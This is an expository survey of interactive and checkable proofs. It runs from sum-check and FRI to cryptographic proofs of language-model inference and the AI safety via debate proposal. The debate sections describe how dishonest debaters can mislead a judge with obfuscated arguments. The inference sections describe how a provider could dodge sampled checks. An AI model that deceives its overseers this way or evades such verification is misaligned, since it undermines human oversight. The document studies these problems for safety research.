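
where the sum runs over all pairs of gates a and b in the lower layer. On actual gates, add(z, a, b) is 1 if gate z adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial mult does the same for multiplication.

The prover starts with a claim about the output. Sum-check reduces it to claims about two values of W, and the verifier merges these into one by asking the prover for W along the line through the two points, much as Lund and colleagues merged claims about two permanents. The procedure then repeats one layer down at a time until it reaches the input, which the verifier has and can evaluate without the prover.

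If each layer has about a million gates, then each gate's number has 20 bits and sum-check over pairs of gates takes 40 rounds. A circuit with 100 such layers has 100 million gates but needs only about 4,000 rounds of sum-check. The verifier saves little work when the computation is a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, because its circuit has many layers. The verifier also needs a quick way to evaluate add and mult, which exists when the wiring follows a regular pattern.

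Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which suits the method especially well. Each entry of the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices is a sum of 4,096 terms, so sum-check takes 12 rounds. Computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual entries, whereas the extra work for the proof grows with the number of entries in a matrix, here about 17 million. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) credits Justin Thaler with the first provers this efficient for matrix products.

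### Folding a polynomial

Writing out a single checkable proof is wasteful, because it has to contain answers for every possible outcome of the verifier's coins. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2016) defines a more flexible system in which the prover supplies one table, the verifier sends random coins, and the prover supplies another table that may depend on them. The exchange can continue for many rounds, and the verifier reads only a few entries of each table. As in Micali's construction, the prover can commit to each table by sending the root of its hash tree, and can compute the coins by hashing.

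FRI, which Eli Ben-Sasson and three co-authors published in 2018, is a low-degree test of this kind. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17 and the polynomial

f(x) = 3 + 2x + x² + 5x³.

The prover commits to the values of f at the eight points 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. These come in pairs x and −x (15 is −2), so their squares are only four points, 1, 4, 13 and 16. The test then runs as follows:

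1. The prover separates the even powers from the odd ones, f(x) = g(x²) + x·h(x²), with g(y) = 3 + y and h(y) = 2 + 5y.
2. The verifier sends a random number, say 6. The prover commits to the values of g + 6h, which is 15 + 14y, at the four squares.
3. The verifier sends another random number, say 4. The same step turns 15 + 14y into 15 + 4 × 14, which is 3 modulo 17. The prover sends this constant.
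4. Only now does the verifier pick a random point, say 2. It reads f(2) = 0 and f(−2) = 14. Half their sum is g(4) = 7, and their difference divided by 4 is h(4) = 5, so the second table should contain 7 + 6 × 5 = 3 at the point 4. It does. The verifier then reads the second table at −4, finds 10, and checks in the same way that the two entries lead to the constant 3.

Each fold halves both the table and the number of coefficients. A polynomial with a million coefficients takes 20 folds, and each check reads two entries from every table. All the tables together are at most twice as long as the first.

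A STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge) uses FRI to check a computation. The prover records the machine's state after each step as one row of a table and encodes each column as a polynomial. The rule that leads from each row to the next becomes an equation between polynomials. If the equation holds at every row, the difference between its two sides is a multiple of the polynomial that is zero exactly at the rows, and dividing the difference by that polynomial gives another polynomial of low degree. If the equation fails at even one row, the division leaves a remainder, and no low-degree polynomial fits most of the table of quotients. FRI tests the table for such a fit. "Transparent" means that nobody has to generate secret values to set up the system. Bun mentions blockchains as one place where people store short non-interactive arguments, also known as SNARKs.

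### How far a table may be from a polynomial

FRI would be unsound if a random fold could easily turn a bad table into a good one. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, describe the property that prevents this, called a proximity gap. For two tables f and g, if f + z·g is close to a low-degree polynomial for sufficiently many numbers z, then f and g are both close to low-degree polynomials. The main question is how large a distance can count as "close" if the property is to hold.

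The length of the proofs depends on how many checks they need. If a table differs from every low-degree polynomial on at least a fraction δ of its entries, called its distance, one check misses the problem with probability about 1 − δ. For a table with twice as many entries as the polynomial has coefficients, theorems cover distances up to the Johnson bound, 1 − √(1/2), or about 0.29. At this distance, 200 checks bring the error down to 2^-100. A conjecture extended this to distances up to 1/2, the code's capacity, where 100 checks would be enough. Designers who relied on the conjecture could roughly halve the length of their proofs.

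In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved the conjecture in this form, along with related ones behind FRI's successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. They proposed modified conjectures that stop at a slightly lower limit. Proving these may be hard, because Crites and Stewart also showed that a strong enough version would settle open questions in coding theory about decoding.

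*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a simpler counterexample. It applies to tables whose points form a multiplicative subgroup of a prime field, like the eight points in the example above. At a distance η below capacity, where η shrinks like 1/log n for tables of n entries, some combinations f + z·g are far from every low-degree polynomial, but the number of combinations that are close to one grows exponentially in 1/η.

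*Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved the best possible gaps for polynomials that the prover evaluates at random points. FRI can't simply switch to random points, because folding needs points that come in pairs x and −x, and the squares of those points must also form such pairs.

The counterexamples lie close to capacity and do not by themselves produce a proof of a false claim. A designer can regain the lost margin by assuming a smaller distance and reading more entries. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes the damage to conjectured security as slight, and discusses what it would take for large systems such as Ethereum to rely on proved bounds instead. The Ethereum Foundation has offered a million-dollar prize for resolving the remaining questions. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) survey these questions in *Open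 Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, and in July 2026 they updated their estimates of what concrete attacks could achieve. Solberg's system from November 2026 uses only proved bounds and has an error of 2^-103, with a hash puzzle contributing 30 of the 103 bits.

### Which model wrote this?

A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell which model answered. The provider may have used a smaller one or cut the reply short. To let customers check, the provider can publish a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then send a reply with a cryptographic proof that those weights produce it from the prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

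Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, where the result depends on the order of the additions, and one changed rounding can alter all the text that follows. Solberg's Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding. Its proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime near 2^31, so a sum that is wrong by exactly that prime would pass as correct. Sable has to enforce a bound on each quantity to rule out such errors, since a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2^29. For functions such as the exponential, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a fixed table. A text of 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) needs about 700 billion of these table lookups.

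The largest model with full proofs is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic built the proof system for it, FlashProve, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The table gives Solberg's figures for both systems and Help Net Security's figures for FlashProve's verifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for zkLLM, an older system.

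| System and model | Prover time | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 398 s for 16,384 tokens | 346 MiB | 40 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | about 220 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per text | 17 s on 24 threads |

Sable and FlashProve each use a single graphics processor. Progress has been fast. The general-purpose compiler in *ZKTorch* (2025) could produce proofs for every model in a standard benchmark for small devices, but *DiFR* (2025) reports that it takes about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. Sable takes about 0.02 seconds per token for a model more than four times as large. The two systems ran on different hardware, however, and ZKTorch's proofs also hide the weights. Proving a text with Sable still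 takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. For FlashProve, Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times per processor.

Methods that need less computation check only a sample. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values of a computation in a hash tree and opens those along a path through the network. Committing takes 6 milliseconds and verification takes 12. But the values are not encoded with an error-correcting code, so a provider that falsifies a few of them will probably go undetected. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reaches Llama-2-70B by proving only some of the layers. If a verifier checked 8 of the model's 80 layers, a provider that tampered with one would go undetected nine times in ten. If the provider derived the sample itself by hashing, as in Micali's construction, it could also retry until the sample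 missed that layer.

### What a proof of inference leaves open

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced the text, but the text can still contain a wrong diagnosis or a flawed piece of mathematics. To check the answer itself, the judge needs a separate claim, for example that a given assignment satisfies a given formula. The proof does help if somebody has tested the same committed model, because the error rate in those tests is evidence of how often the model errs on similar questions. External evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

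The commitment also has to belong to the advertised model. If the weights are secret, the proof shows only that some weights match the commitment and produce the reply. The customer needs another source to confirm that those weights are the advertised model's. The proof also doesn't show where the input came from. Solberg notes that a document the provider adds after the customer's prompt counts as part of the prompt only if the customer can check its origin.

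Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original model at only 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. It loses less on complete tasks, scoring 81.8 percent instead of 83.2 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The provider must serve the integer version, because a proof will generally fail for text from the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's integer model at every position. An optional rule in FlashProve accepts some deviations but gives a weaker guarantee.

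By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token of the reply. It doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words, or detect when the provider cuts a reply short. Sable covers whole replies, checks the sampling and detects shortened replies, but each proof reveals new entries of the same encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, anyone could solve for the weights by linear algebra, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for proofs of whole replies that keep the weights secret.

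The verifier may contain mistakes. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol sound in Lean, but the fast verifier is a separate C++ program without such a proof. The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code all describe the same system.

### Backing a result without revealing it

In March 2026 Google Quantum AI published an estimate that a quantum computer with at most 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. It published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuits, so that others could verify the estimate without attackers getting the design. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that unsupported estimates could themselves damage confidence in these currencies.

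The proved claim is narrower than the estimate. According to Symbolic Software (2026), the researchers proved that they have a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds two points on the elliptic curve for 9,024 pseudo-random inputs. The attack repeats this addition. A circuit that fails on 1 percent of all inputs would have a less than 1 in 10^39 chance of passing this test. One that fails on 0.1 percent would pass about once in 8,300 attempts. The inputs come from a hash, so a dishonest prover could keep making small changes to such a circuit until it passed.

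Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's on every measure, although it had no better circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited memory and logic errors in Google's program for testing the circuit. The cryptography worked as intended, but it proved only that the program had accepted some input. Google fixed the errors, which did not affect its scientific claims.

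Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, writes on his blog that they had not expected the proofs to "survive the year". Elliptic-curve circuits use the same adders and multipliers as many others, so Gidney thinks improvements to one kind of circuit inevitably spread to others. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that other researchers had publicly reproduced and improved the withheld circuits by June. The proof had supported the claim for about two months before people could examine such circuits directly.

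Google's proof was a Groth16 SNARK, which relies on elliptic curves, so the kind of quantum computer it describes could forge such proofs. Kilian's and Micali's arguments, FRI and STARKs rely on hash functions instead. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot rule out an effect on a particular proof system. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of these standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, which is a good sign for hash-based proofs. It is not conclusive, because that scheme, unlike a hash tree that fixes a prover's table, is designed to stay secure even if someone finds collisions. Sable and FlashProve also use BLAKE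 hash functions, which are not part of NIST's standards.

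## Two opposed provers and the debate proposal, 1993 to 2020

Another way to check a strong prover is to have a second prover oppose it. In a debate, one prover argues that a claim is true, the other argues that it is false, and the verifier decides who has won. Debaters have opposite goals and each sees everything the other writes, unlike the separated provers of 1988, which share a goal and must not communicate.

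An opponent makes some claims much easier to check. A single prover needs 300 rounds of sum-check to prove that a formula with 300 variables has no satisfying assignment. In a debate, the opponent can refute a false claim of this kind by writing down a satisfying assignment. If it writes none, the verifier concludes that none exists. But a debate gives the right verdict only if the prover on the right side makes its case well, whereas sum-check will probably catch a false claim however the prover behaves.

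### Moves and countermoves

Consider the claim that there is an x such that for every y there is a z that makes this formula true:

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z)

Player 1 argues for the claim and chooses x and z. Player 0 argues against it and chooses y after x but before z. Player 1 can win by making x true and then setting z equal to y. No fixed assignment can serve as a witness, because the right z depends on y. A witness would have to list Player 1's answers to every possible sequence of opposing moves, and if Player 0 chooses 100 bits, there are 2^100 sequences.

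A debate plays out only one of the possible games, but if both players are perfect, its result settles a claim about the whole tree of games. If Player 1 has a winning strategy, it wins whatever Player 0 does, and if it has none, Player 0 wins. With polynomially many moves, debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class Shamir had shown a single prover can handle if the verifier tosses coins.

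### Reading a few bits of a debate

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They had presented the work at a conference in 1993, a year after the PCP theorem. In their model, the players write out the whole debate, and only then does the verifier toss O(log n) coins and read O(1) bits. If the claim is true, Player 1 has a strategy that always makes the verifier accept. If it is false, Player 0 has a strategy that keeps the chance of acceptance to at most 1/2. Condon and colleagues proved that

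PSPACE = PCD[O(log n), O(1)],

where PCD stands for probabilistically checkable debates. The verifier has the same budget as in the PCP theorem, and the presence of an opponent raises what it can check from NP to PSPACE.

If Player 1 ended the debate with a checkable proof that it won, it could change one of Player 0's 100 moves in its account of the game, and a verifier that reads only a few bits would probably miss the change. Condon and colleagues therefore make the players restate the game as they go. In each round, a player writes a tree that contains every line of play the opponent has put forward so far, and adds the player's own next move to each.

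At the end, the verifier reads the last tree from each player. If both trees follow the rules, they share exactly one path. If this path is a complete game, the verifier substitutes its moves into the formula to see who won.

A losing player can stall, by ignoring the opponent's moves or changing its own, so that the shared path never becomes complete. When that happens, the verifier picks one of Player 1's earlier rounds at random and reads it together with the round before. It checks that each player's earlier tree is still part of that player's final tree, and that Player 1 answered Player 0's latest move. Each round in which a dishonest Player 1 would pass this test makes the shared path longer. With n variables, there can be at most n − 1 such rounds before the path is complete. In a debate of g rounds, the soundness error is therefore at most

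2(n − 1)/(g − 3).

For 100 variables and 4,003 rounds, this is just under 5 percent.

The verifier now reads at most four rounds, but each is a long tree. To let the verifier read individual bits instead of whole rounds, Condon and colleagues use composition and the theorem of Arora and colleagues. The players encode every move with an error-correcting code. Player 1 then adds a final round containing, for each outcome of the verifier's coin flips, a checkable proof that the verifier would accept the decoded trees.

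Player 0 has no reason to cooperate and may write text that is not close to any codeword. Player 1 may then prove that the text is a bad encoding instead. This claim is in NP because a polynomial-time algorithm can decode any text close enough to a codeword, so it also has a checkable proof. The proofs also require inputs that Player 1 has encoded itself, so Player 1 copies Player 0's moves into its own encoding. The verifier compares a random bit of the original with the copy. If the copy differs from the original in more than a fraction ε of the bits, the verifier rejects with probability at least ε/2.

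Like the PCP theorem, the result implies that some problems are hard to approximate. In one, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula, and the problem is to find how many clauses Player 1 can satisfy however Player 0 plays. Approximating this number within some constant factor is PSPACE-hard. Another is based on the game of naming countries that each begin with the last letter of the previous one, and the problem is to find how long Player 1 can keep the game going. Approximating this length is PSPACE-hard even within a factor of n^ε, for some ε > 0.

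In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon and colleagues showed that the verifier can still decide everything in PSPACE when Player 0 makes all its moves at random. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* later shortened the debates. If circuits of size s describe the ordinary debate, the checkable one is longer than s only by a factor that is a power of log s.

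In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that a verifier can still decide every problem in PSPACE when it privately asks each of two opposed provers only one question and receives one answer from each. Privacy adds power when there are many rounds. With polynomially many private questions, a verifier can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

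### Debate as a way to train AI

People often train AI systems by rating their answers, which becomes unreliable when the raters cannot tell whether an answer is right. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training systems to debate each other in front of a person. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

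Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that a particular lemma is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they continue until they disagree about one inference simple enough for the judge to check. Alice cannot then object to an earlier statement, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

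"AI Safety via Debate" estimates how far debate could go by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and giving the agents unlimited computing power. It also matches each length of debate with a way of training AI.

| Statements before the judge decides | Claims the judge can settle | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | supervised learning from examples |
| One | NP | reinforcement learning from ratings |
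| Two | "there is an x such that for every y" | games with two rounds |
| Polynomially many | PSPACE | games of variable length |

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count, say into 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above. Bob points to the upper half, which contains only 10. Alice then splits that count, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For the numbers up to 2^300, 300 splits are enough. Sum-check also reduces a false count to a single value, but it relies on algebra and random numbers, whereas here Bob chooses where to look.

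The debate proposal does not use the PCP theorem. Irving and colleagues take the link between games and PSPACE from Michael Sipser's textbook, and they do not mention PCPs, interactive proofs or the checkable debates of 1993. Their judge reads the whole transcript. The argument requires only that the judge can decide finished debates, so it does not need a formula describing how the judge decides, as arithmetization does.

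Later work does make the connection. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes debate as a model of interactive proofs with two competing provers. Roth's autumn 2026 course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers "AI debate and interactive verification" as one topic.

The PSPACE result assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no errors. For real agents and people, Irving and colleagues assume that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. The honest side may lose if the judge rejects a premise that both agents know to be true. Irving and colleagues also worry that debate follows one line of argument, while many judgements combine a lot of weak evidence.

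### Six pixels

In 2018, language models were too weak to debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few random nonzero pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel, four or six in all, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it found more likely. The agents could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge. Both agents were search programs that tried out 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to evaluate them.

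| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar may change its answer | Honest wins, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge chooses among ten digits when it sees random pixels, but between only two in the debates with commitment. Irving and colleagues accounted for this difference by playing the debates against all nine wrong digits for each image and requiring the honest agent to beat every one.

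Making the liar name its digit in advance accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half with six. The protocols of the 1980s and 1990s also had to stop a prover from adapting its story to the questions. When the liar still succeeded, it had mostly claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the agents could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest agent could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

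The experiment showed that well-chosen evidence from two opposed agents can help a weak judge, at least when the evidence cannot be false. It did not test arguments in language, where a debater can make statements that the judge cannot check.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people in all the roles. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be hard for the judges.

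Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. They introduced cross-examination to prevent a debater from using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later. The opponent may question a copy of the debater that was saved when the statement was made and has not seen the rest of the debate. With human debaters, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that point can answer instead. The copy plays the same role as the second prover in the 1988 protocols, and Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

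They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true and neither debater knows which step is false. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the false one.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors can pick a suitable number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could factor the number.

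Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe in formal logic. To argue for a false statement F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, namely the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A', then A". Both claims hold if A is true. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on whether B is true. The debater can split "if A, then F" in the same way, so each round doubles the number of steps, but only one step is false.

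After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,048,576 steps. An honest debater following it down from the top must guess 20 times which half contains the flaw, with a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching it. A judge who checks 1,000 random steps has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, then after finding all 1,000 steps correct, the judge should still put the chance of a false step at 49.98 percent. Ten more rounds of splitting would make the argument about a billion steps long.

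If the judge could have every step checked, the debate would be unnecessary. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both sides could write out their complete arguments and a program could look for flaws. Rewriting the argument as a PCP would also let a few random queries detect the false step, but somebody would first have to write out every step in a formal language. The hope was that debate would work for arguments too long or too informal to write out this way.

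The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short in terms an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in terms a person can judge. In the physics debates, two honest arguments already had about 30 steps each when less than half of each was written, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only about 55 percent sure that all of them are right.

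An honest debater can try to argue that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This may work for RSA-2048, where proving that a primality test is correct is much easier than factoring the number. But in the physics problems, the debater's confidence often came from having solved many similar problems, which was hard to turn into an argument for the judge.

The results about PSPACE and NEXP avoid this difficulty by assuming debaters who can always find the false step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is a randomized version of NP, in which a prover sends one witness and a polynomial-time verifier checks it using coin tosses. They think experts are justifiably 90 percent confident of many things for which they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument whose every step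 a layperson could check.

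## Human judgement inside the claim, 2020 to 2026

Even if an expert writes out an argument in steps that a careful person could check, a PCP can shorten the checking only if somebody has also written out the rule for accepting a step. The prover must turn that rule into equations or polynomials before it can encode anything. In a formal proof, the rule is a short program. In a review of medical research, one step might be "this trial has no serious flaw", and the rule is that a competent person who read the trial would agree. Nobody can write that rule as a formula. The only option is to ask a person and accept the answer, which makes the person an oracle.

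A theorem relativizes if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem relativizes. Counterexamples like the one in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (Fortnow and Sipser, 1988) work as follows. A prover claims that a black box answers "no" to all 2^300 questions of 300 bits. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If one answer, at a random place, is then changed to "yes", a dishonest prover can carry on the same conversation as before, and a verifier that puts a million questions to the box will almost certainly miss the change. Sum-check can cover as many cases for a formula only because the verifier can evaluate the formula's polynomial at points that are not assignments, whereas the box has no values at such points.

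Almost all oracles cause the same trouble as specially built ones. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1994) used this fact to refute the random oracle hypothesis, which held that any relationship between complexity classes that holds for almost all oracles also holds without one.

A person's answers are not random, but a protocol can rely on their regularity only if that regularity is known. If the judge is a language model with published weights, its verdicts come from an explicit computation, so a cryptographic proof of inference can cover them. Such a proof establishes the model's verdict, which may differ from a person's.

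### Claims that depend on every answer

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, studied whether a verifier can save any work when a computation consults an oracle. They asked because designers of cryptographic proofs often need to prove statements about hash functions or digital signatures, and redesign these functions to suit the proof system. A proof system that could treat the function as a black box would make the redesign unnecessary. They proved that, for several natural oracles, the verifier cannot always save work. With a random oracle, for example, some computations of t steps have no PCP whose verifier's budget grows more slowly than t.

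For example, suppose a computation asks an oracle 1,000 questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. The report is true, the prover supplies a correct proof, and the verifier asks the oracle only 100 of the questions. The verifier must ask at least one of the 1,000 questions with probability at most 1/10. Changing the oracle's answer to that question makes the report false, but the verifier, given the same proof, still accepts at least 90 percent of the time. To accept the false report no more than half the time, it would have to ask at least 500 questions.

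Assuming a prover with limited computing power does not help either, since pretending that one answer was different takes no extra computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (2025) that short arguments like Kilian's and Micali's cannot cover computations that query the random oracle, even if the verifier can interact with the prover.

The verifier can avoid the problem in this example either by getting help from an opponent who knows which answer is false, or by restricting itself to results that a few false answers would not change.

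### Pointing to one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) took the first way. The original debate proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In this version, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an unlimited opponent, and the judge needs much less. The claim being checked is that a set of written instructions, some of which call for a human judgement, leads to a certain result.

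1. Prover A carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including the judgement it expects a person to make wherever one is needed.
2. Prover B names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks this step against the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is a judgement, the judge asks a person.

Take the claim that at least three of five studies are sound. In truth only two are, and A has falsified one entry.

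| Study | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's judgement | sound | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed |
| A's entry | sound | flawed | sound | sound | flawed |
| A's running total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

B names the entry for study 4, a person reads that study and finds the flaw, and A loses. If A instead enters study 4 correctly but still writes a total of 3, B names the addition, and the judge can see without asking anybody that 2 + 0 is not 3. If B attacks a correct step, A wins. One human judgement is enough whether there are five studies or five million. The method also settles the 1,000 answers with an even number of "yes" entries, because B can tell which entry is false.

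The resources needed depend on the computation's number of steps T, its memory use S, and the length l of a question to a person. The last row covers people whose answers vary, and K measures how strongly the result depends on those answers.

| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A states the midpoint, B picks the wrong half, and so on | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
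| A writes out every step, B names one | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| The same, when A already has a witness to check | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| The same, with answers that vary | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The theorems assume that both provers learn in training to predict human judgements accurately. Actual people answer only the judge's questions, and only during training. After training, a user would trust A's answer as long as B raised no objection.

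The greater drawback is that A must write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. Debate was supposed to make this unnecessary, but the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments only because B can go through every step.

### How much the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read from the debate and the input combined. If a circuit of s gates computes the answer, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for the gate's value and the values of its two inputs. The same method works on the circuit that judges a finished debate. A judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE by reading O(log n) bits, provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

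Condon and colleagues' verifier read only a constant number of bits, but that number did not include its reads of the claim. When queries to the input count, any function that depends on all n of its input bits needs at least log₂ n queries, and randomness saves at most three if the error may not exceed 1/3. The paper's figure of about 20 queries for a million-bit input is this lower bound. If the circuit that judges the debate has a trillion gates, the construction takes 43 queries. Finding a function in P that needs log₂ n + 6 queries would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it would show that the function requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound the paper cites is about 5n.

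These counts apply when the judge's rule is a known circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge needs when the rule includes human values or when the debaters have limited computing power.

### When people disagree

Two competent readers may disagree about whether a study is flawed, and the same reader may change their mind. In the 2023 protocol, A therefore states probabilities. Suppose A estimates that 3/4 of people would call a certain study flawed. To decide which answer goes into the record, each prover picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and record "flawed" if the result is below 3/4. For example, 0.62 and 0.71 add up to 1.33, which leaves 0.33, so they record "flawed". The result is fair as long as at least one prover picks honestly. If B objects to the estimate, the judge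 asks many people about the study, and A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4.

Tiny errors in many estimates can add up, so the theorem requires a limit on how much the result depends on them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a computation K-Lipschitz if changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by at most Kδ. K is 1 for a plan to pick one study at random and adopt people's verdict on it. K is about 1,000 for a plan that succeeds only if 1,000 near-certain judgements are all right. K² is then a million, so asking people about all 1,000 steps would take fewer judgements.

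If K is constant, so is the number of judgements, but it is very large. With the paper's figures and K = 1, the judge has to estimate a probability to within 1/600 and asks 192 × 150² × ln 100 people, or about 20 million. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The researchers checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants. The protocol is impractical with these numbers, but it contains a practical idea, which is that a debater should state how divided people would be and lose if the statement is wrong.

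### Estimating instead of refuting

The long arguments that debate was meant for take too much work to write out in full, and following one branch at a time is vulnerable to obfuscation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branches but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true.

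Bob begins by giving a probability for the main claim, and Alice gets a small reward if a coin weighted by that probability agrees with her own answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice declares Bob's probability for the current claim too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
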